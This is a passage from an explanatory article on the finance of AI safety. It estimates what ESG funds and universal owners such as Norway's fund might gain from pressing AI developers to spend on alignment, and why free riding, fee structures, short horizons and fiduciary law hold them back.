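0.01 × $33 trillion = $330 billion

If investors used 1 percent of ESG assets to encourage responsible AI, that sum would be about 7,000 times the $46 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2023.

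Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that the two amounts are not comparable, and the $330 billion is not a forecast. The 1 percent is an assumption, and the pools overlap because pension funds invest in hedge funds and private equity. More importantly, a grant pays researchers' salaries, while an investor who buys existing shares pays another investor and expects to make a profit. Even if all $330 billion bought new shares and the developers put 2 percent of it into alignment research, the research would receive only $6.6 billion, though that would still be a huge increase.

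Inconsistent ESG measures have let companies look greener without changing much, and Tomei and colleagues fear similar "safety washing" in AI.

### The universal owner

A stronger financial argument applies to funds that own a slice of everything. In the earlier accident example, a company worth $1.2 trillion could spend $2 billion to lower the chance of a ruinous accident by 0.1 percentage points. Suppose the accident would also wipe $13 trillion off share prices elsewhere. An investor with 1 percent of every company in the world then pays and gains

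Cost: 0.01 × $2 billion = $20 million

Gain on other shares: 0.01 × 0.001 × $13 trillion = $130 million

It also saves $12 million on its stake in the developer. A founder who owned 1 percent of the developer and nothing else would pay the same $20 million but save only $12 million, so the two would vote differently even if they agreed about the danger.

Norway's fund, which owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, would pay $30 million and gain $195 million on its other holdings. Such an owner should support a great deal of safety spending out of self-interest alone. Yet hardly anyone has acted publicly as this argument suggests, apart from SOC Investment Group, which advises such funds and wanted Anthropic's listing delayed.

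One reason is that funds can free ride. If one large fund persuades the developer to spend more on safety, every other fund gets the same protection for nothing, so each prefers to let another do the work. Fund managers also receive only a small part of their fund's gain. An index fund manager who charges 0.05 percent a year would earn $65,000 in annual fees from a $130 million gain, which would not pay for one specialist in AI risk.

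Managers also have to show results long before most of the benefit would arrive. If only a tenth of the reduction in risk came within three years, the gain over that period would be $13 million, against a cost of $20 million. A manager who expected clients to judge the fund on its three-year record would have reason to vote no.

Nobody can measure the probabilities either. The investor breaks even on its other shares if the spending cuts the chance of the accident by

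$2 billion / $13 trillion ≈ 0.015 percentage points

or about 1 in 6,500. That is a low bar, but no test could show whether an alignment program had cleared it. The argument also stops working for expensive delays. If slowing AI reduced the value of the world's shares by 0.1 percent, owners would lose $130 billion, ten times the $13 billion that the lower risk is worth to them. A universal owner could therefore want more alignment research and still oppose a long pause.

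The law also complicates ESG investing, because American pension managers must act solely in their members' interest. This duty does not rule out the universal owner's argument, which is about members' money. But a manager often runs both a broad index fund and a technology fund, and a vote that makes one developer spend $2 billion on safety may help the index fund's clients while costing the technology fund's clients money. Courts have also become stricter. In January 2025 a federal judge in Texas ruled that American Airlines had been disloyal to its employees by letting BlackRock pursue ESG goals with their retirement savings, though he later awarded no damages.

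Universal owners could overcome free riding by jointly asking every developer to take the same precautions. The eleven states say BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street did something close to this to the coal industry. If the states' theory is sound, a joint request that all AI developers slow down would carry much the same legal risk.
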